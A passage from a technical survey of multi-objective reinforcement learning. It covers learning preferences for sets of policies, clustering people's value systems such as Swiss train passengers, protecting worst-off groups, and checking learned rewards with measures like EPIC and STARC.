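MORAL has to learn about a user while it trains her policy. Hayes and colleagues recommend training a single policy when designers know what the user wants and don't expect it to change. If her preferences are unknown or likely to change, they recommend training a set of policies that includes a good one for every preference she might have.

The set can be separate policies, each trained with its own weights, or one neural network that takes the weights as an extra input. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019) uses envelope Q-learning to train such a network to estimate the vector of future rewards for each state, action and weighting. When the algorithm updates the estimate for one weighting, it also checks whether an estimate learned for another weighting scores higher under the current one.

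For example, suppose the network predicts returns of (4, 4) from the next state given input weights of (0.5, 0.5), and (10, 1) given (0.8, 0.2). Under equal weights, these score 4 and 5.5, so the update for equal weights uses (10, 1). Training for one kind of owner therefore also helps the other.

Engineers have begun to use such networks for humanoid robots in work such as *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) and *PCHC* (2026).

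### Measuring a set of policies

The most common measure of a set of policies is its hypervolume. With two objectives, each policy is a point on a graph. We choose a reference point that is worse than all of them and draw the rectangle between it and each policy. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three objectives it is a volume, and so on.

Expected utility is the average score that users get if each picks the best policy in the set for her own weights. Maximum utility loss is the most that any user could lose by choosing from this set instead of from all the policies that might be best for someone:

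loss(S) = max over w of [best score under w from any policy − best score under w from S]

The full-time courier (10, 0), the full-time helper (0, 10) and the compromise (4, 4) show how the measures can give conflicting results. In the table, all delivery weights from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and the rest of the weight is on helping.

| Set of policies | Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | Expected utility | Maximum utility loss |
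|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier and helper | 21 | 300 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Compromise only | 25 | 196 | 4 | 6 |
| All three | 37 | 316 | 7.5 | 0 |

The compromise alone has a larger hypervolume than the courier and helper together when measured from the nearer reference point, but a smaller one when measured from the more distant point. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that hypervolume is sensitive to the reference point, whereas expected utility doesn't need one. Adding the compromise to the other two increases the hypervolume from either point, even though no user whose utility is a weighted sum would choose it. This is why Hayes and colleagues consider hypervolume unsuitable when utility is known to be linear.

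Maximum utility loss also depends on what kinds of preferences we allow. An owner who scores a run by the smaller of its two totals would lose 4 points if she had to choose between the courier and the helper. Calculating the loss requires the best possible policies, which researchers rarely know. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) substitutes the best policies found across all its training runs. It calls a related worst-case measure pessimistic, because one missing policy is enough for a bad result even if the set covers everything else.

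A network that takes weights as input can also learn both policies but match them to the wrong owners. Suppose it gives the helper to owners who mostly want deliveries, and the courier to everyone else. Its hypervolume doesn't change, but the average owner gets 2.5 points instead of 7.5. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) similarly notes that a high hypervolume doesn't show how reliable the network is for any single request. Expected utility should therefore be calculated from the policy the network actually produces for each weighting, as in *One Policy, Many Styles*.

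### Learning the rewards for a set

These methods usually assume that someone has written a reward for each objective. Mu and colleagues instead learn the rewards from comparisons under stated weights, and train one envelope Q-learning network on the learned rewards. In each session, a simulated teacher judges 300 pairs of clips under each of ten weightings, for 3,000 answers in total. At the pace of Christiano's raters, one session would take a person two and a half to four hours.

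The program updates the reward network after each session and recalculates the rewards of all its stored experience. Envelope Q-learning reuses old experience, so without this relabelling it would train on a mixture of old and new rewards.

Mu and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks clips of every length exactly as the teacher does, the best policy under that reward is also best for the teacher. Another result gives the clip length at which comparing clips is enough to compare whole policies. With a discount factor of 0.99, weighted rewards of at most 1 per step and a difference of at least 1 point between clips, that length is more than 500 steps. Their experiments used clips of 3 to 10 steps. This is less of a problem in tasks that end quickly, but the proof doesn't explain the results in the other tasks. The network is also trained on weighted sums, so despite the theorem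 about questions on single values, nothing in its training leads it to a compromise like (4, 4).

They compared their method with an "oracle", the same learning algorithm trained on the true rewards:

- **Deep Sea Treasure.** A submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. The method came close to the oracle in expected utility.
- **Fruit Tree.** An agent picks a path through a tree to a fruit with six nutrients. The method matched the oracle's expected utility and had a larger hypervolume.
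- **Resource Gathering.** An agent collects gold and a gem while avoiding enemies. Expected utility was close to the best possible, but the hypervolume was worse than the oracle's.
- **Energy storage.** A controller balances the cost of electricity against wear on the storage system. The method had higher expected utility than the oracle and a similar hypervolume.
- **Highway driving.** A car balances speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions. The method did better than the oracle on both measures.

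The learned rewards were probably easier to train on than the true rewards. The authors instead think preferences guide learning more flexibly, but the teacher calculated its answers from the true rewards, so the answers can't have added any knowledge about what was wanted. On the highway, the oracle's performance rose, dropped sharply and recovered slowly, while the new method stayed stable, so the oracle was not an upper limit on performance.

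### One reward per teacher

LEMUR, which Adikari and colleagues published in July 2026, is for several teachers who want different things. It gives each teacher a separate reward network, so one teacher's answers never affect another's reward. Training has three stages:

1. The agent explores, earning a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The stored experience supplies the clips for all later questions.
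2. Each teacher compares pairs of 50-step clips, and the program trains that teacher's reward network on the answers.
3. Six policies train on different weightings of the teachers' rewards and share all their experience. The program returns to stage 2 at regular intervals and relabels the shared experience after each update.

The output is the six policies, and each person picks the one that suits her. The answers do not determine how much each teacher counts.

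Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR with simulated teachers on landing a spacecraft, controlling a hopping robot and a running robot, and closing a drawer with a robot arm. In the running task, one teacher put 60% of the weight on speed and 40% on saving energy, and the other did the reverse. Of the methods they compared, LEMUR came closest overall to an oracle given the true rewards. On the running robot, it achieved over 90% of the oracle's return even when the teachers' weights were 90–10 and 10–90. With three and four teachers, its performance stayed close to the oracle's.

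They adapted Mu's method for comparison by pooling the teachers' answers. These are the average hypervolumes, which can only be compared within a row:

| Task | LEMUR | Mu's method, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 11,000 | 10,900 |
| Hopping robot | 3.67 million | 2.27 million |
| Running robot | 48.6 million | 49.0 million |
| Closing a drawer | 2.40 million | 3.03 million |

Only the hopping result shows a clear difference. The drawer results varied so much between repetitions that the apparent lead is weak evidence. On the running robot, the hypervolumes were almost equal. But on a measure that gives more weight to the worse-off teacher, LEMUR's best compromise scored 4,886, compared with 3,313 for the adapted method.

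A single agent trained on the average of the teachers' learned rewards made almost no progress. The LEMUR paper concludes that combining conflicting rewards into one harms performance. But for the running robot, averaging the two teachers' rewards weights them 50–50, which is no more unusual than the weightings LEMUR's policies used. The single agent also had no other policies to share experience with, and removing this sharing from LEMUR hurt its performance more than any other change tested. The lack of shared experience may explain the failure better than averaging does.

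Adikari and colleagues also rebuilt MORAL for these tasks. On the hopping robot, MORAL's returns rose until midway through training and then declined. They attribute the decline to MORAL's fixed rewards, which become unreliable when the policy reaches states that the experts never visited. This explanation is plausible, since Peschl's group had already found that retraining on learned rewards lowered performance.

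However, rewards in the rebuilt version depend only on the state, while in the original they can also depend on the agent's actions. The teachers in the running and hopping tasks care about energy, which depends directly on the robot's actions, so this version of MORAL couldn't fully represent their preferences. The scoring also favoured LEMUR. Each teacher's score came from the best recent run by any policy in the set, so LEMUR could use a different policy for each teacher, while MORAL had one policy for both. This is fair if each person can have her own robot, but not if they have to share one.

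Only one trial, on the running robot, used human teachers, and they were the authors themselves. One wanted fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each answered 200 questions in under half an hour, and LEMUR produced a gait that balanced the two preferences. Each simulated teacher on this task answered 3,900 questions by default, which could take a person nearly ten hours at the same pace, though as few as 260 gave adequate policies. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues for tests with real people because methods can compare differently with simulated teachers.

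### One policy or a set?

For a single owner with stable preferences, MORAL's approach is usually the better choice because it trains only for the trade-offs she seems to want. Peschl and colleagues add that learned rewards, unlike carefully designed ones, may have few interesting trade-offs, so many policies in a full set would be wasted.

The training needed to cover every trade-off also grows quickly with the number of rewards. If we vary the weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 combinations for three rewards and 3,003 for six. A network that takes the weights as input doesn't need separate training for each combination, but it still has to learn how behaviour should change across all of them.

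MORAL can reuse the experts' rewards, but it needs another 8 million steps of policy training for each new owner of a delivery robot. If training one network for all weights takes five times as long as training a policy for one owner, the single network takes less training in total from the sixth owner onwards. Training one policy for each group of people with similar weights, such as the groups that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues look for, would take an amount in between.

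Training a set of policies in advance also makes it easier to ask questions, because the owner doesn't have to wait for training between questions. She can answer 25 in one sitting and get her robot immediately. Promptable Behaviors works this way, training one network on known rewards and then inferring a user's weights from comparisons, demonstrations or language.

Designers can't skip this training by blending two finished policies. On the running robot, Adikari and colleagues averaged the network parameters of policies trained for each teacher. An equal blend had returns of only 820 for one teacher and 498 for the other, while a blend closer to one of the original policies had returns of 2,428 and 1,548.

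Changing preferences are another reason to train a set of policies. Mu and colleagues give the example of an energy operator who cares more about cost when electricity is expensive and more about wear when the system is under stress. With their network, the operator only has to change the input weights. MORAL would need more training, and its posterior would also adapt slowly because it treats old answers as permanently valid. After ten answers favouring deliveries, the owner may have to give ten equally informative answers favouring helping before the posterior returns to even odds.

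A network that accepts any weights can also behave in ways that nobody has checked. If an owner puts nearly all the weight on deliveries, the robot may start breaking vases. *PCHC* could help because it lets users adjust the weights on several objectives but always applies a separate reward for the essential task. A delivery robot could similarly have a fixed penalty for breaking vases, while owners adjust the balance between packages and people.

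## Learning the value systems of a group

One owner can answer all 25 of MORAL's questions, but a railway that suggests trips to hundreds of passengers may have only nine answers from each, so it has to decide whose answers to pool. Fitting a separate model to each passenger preserves their differences, but nine answers are very little evidence for three value weights, and one mistaken answer can distort them. A single model for everyone has plenty of data but describes an average that may not match any actual passenger. A compromise is to sort passengers into a few clusters and fit one set of value weights to each cluster.

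Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) define a society's value system as a shared grounding, a few sets of value weights, and an assignment of each person to one of those sets.

### Measuring a description of a group

Suppose Anna, Bruno, Clara and David each compare the same four pairs of trains, and each pair has a fast train and a comfortable one. Across the four pairs, the fast train leads on speed by 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the comfortable train leads on comfort by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Someone with weight w on speed and 1 − w on comfort should take the fast train if w is above 0.2 in pair 1, 0.4 in pair 2, 0.6 in pair 3 and 0.8 in pair 4.

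| Passenger | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | fast | fast | fast | comfortable |
| Bruno | fast | fast | fast | fast |
| Clara | fast | comfortable | comfortable | comfortable |
| David | comfortable | comfortable | comfortable | comfortable |

Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that her cluster's weights predict, averaged over everyone. Suppose Anna and Bruno are in a cluster with w = 0.7, and Clara and David are in one with w = 0.3. The weights predict all of Anna's and Clara's choices and three out of four each for Bruno and David, so representativeness is (1 + 0.75 + 1 + 0.75)/4 = 0.875. With one weight for all four passengers, it can't exceed 0.625.

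Conciseness measures how distinct the clusters are. For every two clusters, we compute the share of comparisons on which their weights predict different choices, and take the smallest. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 predict different choices on pairs 2 and 3, so conciseness is 0.5. A value near 0 means at least two clusters are nearly duplicates.

Coherence measures agreement on what the values mean, so it uses answers about one value at a time. Suppose everyone agrees about which trains are faster and which are more comfortable, except that Bruno, who hates changing trains, finds the fast train in pair 4 more comfortable. The shared grounding then has a coherence of 1 for speed and (1 + 0.75 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.94 for comfort, or 0.97 overall. Bruno's choice in pair 4 may therefore have another explanation, which is that he cares about comfort as much as Anna does but means something different by it.

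Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues look for the grounding with the highest coherence and, given that, the clusters that maximise conciseness / (1 − representativeness). This ratio is adapted from the Dunn index, a standard score for clusterings. Here is how it ranks some descriptions of the four passengers:

| Weights on speed | Representativeness | Conciseness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.625 | undefined | undefined |
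| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.875 | 1 | 8 |
| One weight per passenger | 1 | 0.25 | infinite |

Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 predict the passengers' answers no better than 0.7 and 0.3, but they double the ratio because the two clusters then disagree about every pair. Maximising the ratio can therefore make groups look more polarised than their answers justify. The ratio also ranks a separate model for each passenger above any clustering, because the separate models fit so few answers perfectly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) instead minimise (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness), which gives priority to representativeness. This objective still favours exaggerated differences between groups, but less strongly.

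### Assigning people and refitting the weights

The clustering method comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, who sorted users of a language model by their comparisons of its answers. In their version, each cluster has a complete reward model of its own. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the clusters a shared grounding and let only the value weights differ:

1. Start with a random grounding network and random weights for each cluster.
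2. Assign each person to the cluster whose weights best predict her overall choices.
3. Adjust the weights and the grounding together, so that they predict the overall choices and the answers about single values more accurately. A further term in the loss pushes the most similar clusters apart.
4. If coherence on some value is below the best level so far, increase the penalty for errors about that value.
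5. Return to step 2.

This procedure can settle on a poor grouping, since each round only improves on the current one. The program therefore keeps several candidate solutions, occasionally adds or removes a cluster at random, and discards the worst candidates.

Step 3 adjusts the grounding and the weights together because comparisons on a single value give only the order of the options. Suppose a passenger ranks three trips A, C, B on speed and B, C, A on comfort, and prefers A to B and B to C overall. Scores of (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.3, 0.3) for C match her rankings on both values, and weights of (0.6, 0.4) give the right overall order. Scoring C at (0.3, 0.7) also matches both rankings, but then no weights give the right overall order. A scores higher than B overall only if speed has more weight than comfort, and in that case C also scores higher than B. Only her overall preferences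 rule out this second set of scores. On the train data described below, representativeness for a single cluster was 0.807 when the grounding and weights were fitted together and 0.750 when the grounding was fitted first.

### Swiss train passengers

The 2025 study used an existing survey in which 388 people in Switzerland each made nine choices between two train routes, 3,492 choices in all. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway, which is the time between trains. These were one-off choices between complete routes, not trajectories.

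The values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues generated the answers about single values from the route data, without asking the passengers what these words meant to them. For instance, they counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. The learned grounding reached a perfect coherence of 1, but this shows only that the network reproduced the researchers' definitions, not that the passengers agreed on them.

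With one cluster, the model put nearly all the weight on comfort. The paper suggests that the model exploited a gap in the definition of comfort. In 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other had a shorter headway. The definition didn't settle which was more comfortable, so the model could rank either one higher.

Two clusters had the best ratio but raised representativeness only to 0.815. The authors preferred three, which raised it to 0.845, with a conciseness of 0.43. These are averages over ten runs:

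| Main value | Passengers | Representativeness | Average income | Business trips | Shopping trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort (weight 0.92) | 262 | 0.865 | $75,100 | 6% | 9% |
| Time (0.70) | 88 | 0.797 | $84,100 | 23% | 3% |
| Cost (0.89) | 38 | 0.816 | $69,300 | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | 0.845 | $76,500 | 9% | 8% |

The algorithm had no access to income or trip purpose, so these links are some evidence that the clusters reflect real differences. The link between time and business trips is the strongest. About 20 of the 88 passengers in that cluster were travelling on business, compared with the 8 expected from the overall share. The link between cost and shopping is much weaker than the reported 92% increase suggests, because it amounts to about six shoppers instead of the expected three.

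The improvement from 0.807 to 0.845 could also be partly luck, because each person joins whichever cluster happens to fit her nine answers best. This effect is probably small. If everyone had the same weights and departed from them at random in one choice out of five, adding a second cluster that differed from the first on four of the nine choices would raise representativeness by only about 0.006.

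Trip purpose raises a harder problem of interpretation because each passenger answered for one kind of trip. Someone who pays for speed on a business trip may look for the cheapest ticket when she goes shopping, so the clusters may be groups of trips rather than people. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that future work should separate people's goals from their values.

They also fitted an ordinary reward model to everyone's choices, using the same network but without requiring it to respect the values. It reached a representativeness of 0.964, which they take to mean that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values. But the model may have memorised many of the answers. The network has about 2,700 adjustable parameters for 3,492 choices, and they appear to have scored the models on the same choices used to train them. If so, the figures for the clusters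 may also be somewhat too high.

### From single choices to trajectories

The 2026 method, SVSL-P, extends the clustering to sequential decisions and also trains behaviour for each cluster. It begins with a stored set of comparisons and clusters people until coherence and representativeness both reach 0.85. After that, it alternates between acting, asking and learning:

1. The agent acts according to the weights of a randomly chosen cluster, and the program stores the trajectories.
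2. At regular intervals, the program shows pairs of these trajectories to a random selection of people. They say which is better overall and which is better for each value.
3. The program reassigns people to clusters and refits the weights and the grounding. It merges two clusters if their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.
4. The program recalculates the rewards of the stored experience and trains a single policy network that takes the weights as input.

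Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested SVSL-P on two simulated societies. The one in the smaller version of Firefighters had 15 members with five different sets of weights, and the one in the car environment with achievement, safety and comfort had 28 members with 14 sets. They compared SVSL-P with Mu's preference-based method, which learns rewards for many weightings but does not look for groups, so the researchers assigned people to evenly spaced weightings after training. They also tested a version of SVSL-P that learned only from the stored comparisons. In this table, representativeness is calculated on comparisons that the researchers held back from the stored set, and the maximum utility loss is for the policies of the selected clusters.

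| Environment | Method | Representativeness | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | SVSL-P | 0.968 | 0.17 |
| Firefighters | Mu's method | 0.922 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters | Stored comparisons only | 0.915 | 46.7 |
| Car | SVSL-P | 0.908 | 1.52 |
| Car | Mu's method | 0.890 | 1.78 |
| Car | Stored comparisons only | 0.771 | 18.6 |

In Firefighters, the version without online questions predicted choices almost as well as Mu's method, but its policies performed very badly. The best policies score between about 5 and 7.5 points on a value, so a loss of 46.7 suggests the agent spent most of its 50 steps on pointless actions, each of which loses a point. The learned rewards predicted people's answers about the stored trajectories but were inaccurate for other behaviour. Training then steers the agent towards behaviour that those rewards score too highly. Online questions help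 because they cover the trajectories that the current policy produces.

SVSL-P's advantage over Mu's method is smaller, especially in the car environment. SVSL-P started with the stored comparisons, which Mu's method did not have, so Mu's method got 250,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

In Firefighters, only 47.1% of the cluster weights that SVSL-P learned led to policies on the true Pareto front, compared with 40.8% for Mu's method. But the remaining policies usually fell just short of the front, as the maximum loss was 0.17.

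The clusters were barely distinct. Conciseness was 0.049 in Firefighters and 0.044 in the car environment, so the two most similar clusters disagreed on only about one comparison in twenty. Sometimes two clusters had the same policy. SVSL-P found four or five clusters in Firefighters, depending on the run. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that many different weights in these environments lead to nearly the same preferences.

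The number of questions would be impractical for real people. According to the supplement to the 2026 paper, the Firefighters program asked 11 simulated people about 300 pairs every 500 steps. Over 200,000 steps, each person judged about 88,000 pairs and gave three answers for each. At the pace of Christiano's raters, this would take each person 220 to 370 hours. The authors acknowledge that real applications would require fewer questions. The simulated people also shared exactly the same grounding, so the experiments did not test how the method handles people like Bruno.

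### Personal models without clusters

Other methods represent each user by a short list of learned numbers, called a user embedding, which the reward model takes as an extra input. Users with similar answers get similar embeddings, so the model can apply what it learned from earlier users to a new user who answers similarly. These methods don't require choosing the number of clusters or assigning people who fall between two groups to one of them.

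The drawback of embeddings is that people can't interpret them. A passenger who sees that the system gives comfort a weight of 0.92 can object that she cares more about price, but the numbers in an embedding have no such labels. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid embeddings for this reason, and accept that their method needs more data for new people. When two clusters disagree on only one comparison in twenty, a newcomer would have to answer about twenty random questions to reach one that helps tell the clusters apart. Choosing questions by information gain would reduce that number considerably.

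### Protecting the worst-off group

Clusters and embeddings both work best when each person can have her own policy. A shared policy needs some way to settle conflicts between people's preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues propose training it to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. Their algorithm first learns a reward for each group, then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and improves the policy for that group.

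To show what happens to a minority without such a rule, they used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with conflicting preferences about chatbot answers. A single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equally large. Its accuracy fell to 49% when the other group was twice as large and to 42%, worse than chance, when it was ten times as large.

Judged by the minority's preferences, the policy trained for the worst-off group beat the original chatbot in 60% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the single reward at a ratio of ten to one beat it in 45%. The difference is uncertain because there were only 50 test prompts, but the same pattern appeared with two other pairs of groups. In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The single reward led to long, positive reviews, while the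 new rule led to short, positive ones. These two preferences were easy to satisfy together, unlike preferences for a fast train and a cheap one.

Suppose 100 owners with conflicting wishes share the delivery robot. Ninety have weights of (0.8, 0.2) on deliveries and helping, and the other 10 have weights of (0.2, 0.8). The full-time courier, with returns of (10, 0), is worth 8 points to each owner in the majority and 2 to each in the minority. The rule prefers the compromise of (4, 4), which is worth 4 to everyone. If the robot can alternate between full-time delivering and full-time helping, everyone averages 5, which is better still. Compared with the full-time courier, alternating takes 3 points from each of the 90 owners and gives 3 to each of the 10, and the rule would make the same choice if the minority were a single owner.

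The rule also requires scores that are comparable across groups. Adding 10 points to every score in the minority's learned reward would not change any predicted choice, but the majority would then be the worst-off group under every policy, and the rule would choose the courier. We cannot tell from comparisons within a group which scale is right.

### Who decides

Suppose the Swiss railway has to choose one timetable. It knows that 262 of its passengers mostly want comfort, 88 want speed and 38 want low fares, but it still has to decide how to weigh these groups. It could follow the largest group, compromise between all three, or give priority to the cost-conscious passengers, who also have the lowest average income.

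Peschl and colleagues acknowledge in the MORAL paper that technical methods alone cannot settle which values an agent should have, but they argue that methods for learning and trading off conflicting values can make the problem easier.

Giving each group its own policy, as SVSL-P does, avoids the question. This suits an app that recommends routes, but not a timetable or a robot that several people share.

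A formula can also combine the groups' weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention earlier work on a family of such formulas that ranges from maximum utility to maximum fairness. Suppose seven people put a weight of 0.9 on speed and three put 0.2 on it. Minimising the total distance to everyone's weight gives a consensus weight of 0.9, minimising the total squared distance gives 0.69, and minimising the largest distance gives 0.55. All three methods are reasonable, so someone still has to choose between them. That choice may be easier to debate before people know which group will benefit.

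In MORAL, one person instead answers all the comparisons and so determines which Pareto-optimal policy the agent learns. Peschl and colleagues present this as a way to keep humans in charge of the trade-offs, and it does make clear who is responsible. The person can also judge particular cases without first committing to a general formula.

Only norms that the experts share are protected from a hostile arbiter, as the vases were. Where the experts disagree, the arbiter can give one expert's reward a weight close to zero, and the people who agree with that expert have no further say. Groups that supplied no demonstrations have even less protection, because none of the rewards has to reflect what they want.

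Clustering could better inform such an arbiter. Before she chose between two trajectories, the system could show her how each group would score them, so she would know how much worse off her choice would leave the cost-conscious passengers. It is an open question whether this would make her decisions fairer, because MORAL's simulation of a judge did not include weighing other people's preferences against the judge's own.

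## Checking whether the elicited preferences are right

Designers need to know whether the learned weights describe the people who gave the answers. They can check this in ways that range from predicting a person's next answer to asking her whether she accepts the resulting robot. The later checks take more effort, but a system that passes the early ones can still fail them.

### Predicting new answers

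Designers usually start by setting some comparisons aside, fitting the model to the rest, and counting how many of the withheld answers it predicts. Suppose it predicts 90 out of 100. If the comparisons are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) ≈ 0.06

so the true accuracy is probably between 84% and 96%. With 25 comparisons, as many as MORAL's delivery experiment used in total, the margin is 12 points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 385. The formula fails near 100%, where it gives 25 correct predictions out of 25 a margin of zero. A model that is right only 89% of the time would also get all 25 right about once in twenty tests.

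Ten answers from each of ten people give less information than one answer from each of 100 people, because a model that is wrong about someone's preferences will probably get several of that person's answers wrong. If the correlation between results for the same person is 0.2, the 100 answers from ten people carry as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 36, independent answers. The margin of error is then 10 percentage points instead of 6.

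The test set also needs its own trajectories. If run A wins all ten of its comparisons in the training data, a large network can memorise that A is good and predict that it will win an eleventh, without learning anything about safety or speed. Dividing the runs before asking any questions avoids wasting answers. If the designers instead collect answers about random pairs from 100 runs and then reserve 20 runs for testing, only 4% of the pairs contain two test runs, while 32% mix a test run with a training run and can't be used for either purpose.

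The designers can test whether the system has learned one owner's weights by using it to predict her later answers, but to show that it will work for new owners, they have to split the data by person. They withhold some people entirely, fit weights to a few answers from each of them, and predict the rest of their answers.

Active selection picks questions whose answers the robot can't yet predict, so those questions make a poor test of the learned preferences. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* recommends test questions that represent the setting where the reward will be used. For example, if people judge simulated runs but the reward will guide a real robot, the test should contain real runs.

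A useless model can look accurate if one run is better on every value in most test pairs. If 80% of the pairs are like this, any positive weights predict those answers correctly, so a model that guesses on the other 20% still scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. Accuracy on the pairs where values conflict is much more informative, especially when compared with that of a model that weights all values equally.

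### Recovering known weights

In a simulation, the designers know the true weights and can compare the learned ones with them. They should score weights and behaviour separately, because in Roadworld the routes matched perfectly while several weights were wrong. They can also check the posterior by simulating 100 owners with weights drawn at random from the starting distribution. For each weight, about 90 of the 100 90% intervals should contain the true value. If only 60 do, the intervals are too narrow, and the system may stop asking questions too early.

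Simulated experts usually answer according to the same model that the system is fitting. In the experiments by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the same Bradley-Terry formula produced the graded labels and trained the networks. Success in such a test shows that the code works and that the answers contain enough information to find the weights, but it isn't evidence that people answer this way. MORAL's delivery judge is a partial exception because it compares ratios, which a weighted sum can't represent exactly.

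Designers can avoid this circularity by giving the simulated expert properties that the system doesn't assume. The simplest option is a different answer model, such as regret or the four-answer model by Drago and colleagues. Or the expert could score a run by the smaller of its two totals, so that she prefers (4, 4) to both (10, 0) and (0, 10). No weighted sum ranks (4, 4) above both, so the system can get at most one of these two comparisons right, however many answers it collects.

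The expert could also care about something that isn't on the list of values. Suppose a simulated driver wants to save time and avoid noise, but the system models only time and fuel. If driving on noisy roads also uses more fuel, the system will predict her choices well but wrongly infer that she wants to save fuel. The error appears only when the test includes quiet roads where driving uses a lot of fuel. Correlated values need the same kind of test, with values that are correlated across the training roads but not across the test roads.

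Finally, the designers can change the dynamics after learning, for example by moving a door or making the floor slippery, and train a new policy on the reward already learned, without new queries. None of these tests replaces human data, but they show the designers what each kind of failure looks like before they have to recognise it in people's answers.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

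A simulation also allows a direct comparison of the learned reward with the true one. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that subtracting one from the other number by number doesn't work. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 makes the difference huge but changes no decision. A tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank all policies in opposite orders.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that avoids both problems, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The first step removes charges that cancel out later, like the 5 points that a robot lost on entering a hallway and regained on leaving it. It replaces each reward R with

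C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. The term γR(s′, A, S′) is the discounted reward for a random step out of the new state. For a step into the hallway, it contains the refund, which cancels the charge.

The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps, and converts it to

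distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether this distance predicts behaviour. They learned rewards from simulated data in a maze, trained new policies on them, and repeated the training in a maze with the wall in a different place. Returns closer to zero are better:

| Reward | Distance from true reward | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
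|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial inverse method, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial inverse method, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The adversarial method learned two bad rewards, but the policies it trained alongside them did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Checking only those policies would therefore have missed the problem. The same weakness may explain why MORAL's learned rewards worked less well for newly trained policies.

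The measured distance between two rewards depends on which steps the sample includes. Gleave et al. built a reward that matched the true one everywhere except at a remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.02 on random movements, practically zero on an expert's movements, and 0.40 on a mix of the two. A policy trained on this reward had a return of about −30.

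A broad sample creates a different problem. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate, and proposes an alternative that accounts for which steps the environment allows. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the case where the sample contains only a few of the possible steps.

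Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much return a policy can lose, even in a new environment, but the limit is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of typical size 1, the limit for a distance of 0.07 is at least 112, while a policy that earned 1 point on every step would collect only 100 in total. Skalse and colleagues define the loss more broadly and show that EPIC gives no guarantee under that definition. Their own STARC distances limit this loss from above and below, but depend on the transition probabilities of one particular environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that a STARC distance of 0 means two rewards rank policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. It also reports that almost all pairs of rewards are close to 0.5, so a distance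 of 0.4 is barely better than picking a reward at random.

When there are several values, EPIC can fail to detect important errors because it ignores scale. It gives a distance of zero between the true sustainability scores and the same scores halved, even though halving them led the traveller to take the wrong route. Designers should also measure the distance between the weighted totals.

With real people there is no true reward to compare against. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards learned by different methods, reasoning that several methods are more likely to agree on a correct answer. But they can also agree on a mistake. If the courier avoids the corridor because she believes it is locked, every method could infer that she dislikes it.

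### Watching the trained policy

Good behaviour is more direct evidence, but many wrong reward functions also produce it. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a person likes place A best, then B, then C, while the robot has learned the order A, C, B. The robot goes to A, as it should. If someone blocks the way to A, it goes to C, the person's least favourite. A good test is therefore to remove the robot's first choice and see what it chooses next.

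Bad behaviour is ambiguous too, because it can come from a wrong reward or from poor training. The designers can tell these apart by scoring the policy's runs and the expert's demonstrations with the learned reward. If the demonstrations score higher, the training has failed to find behaviour that earns a higher reward. If the policy scores higher but people prefer the demonstrations, the reward is wrong.

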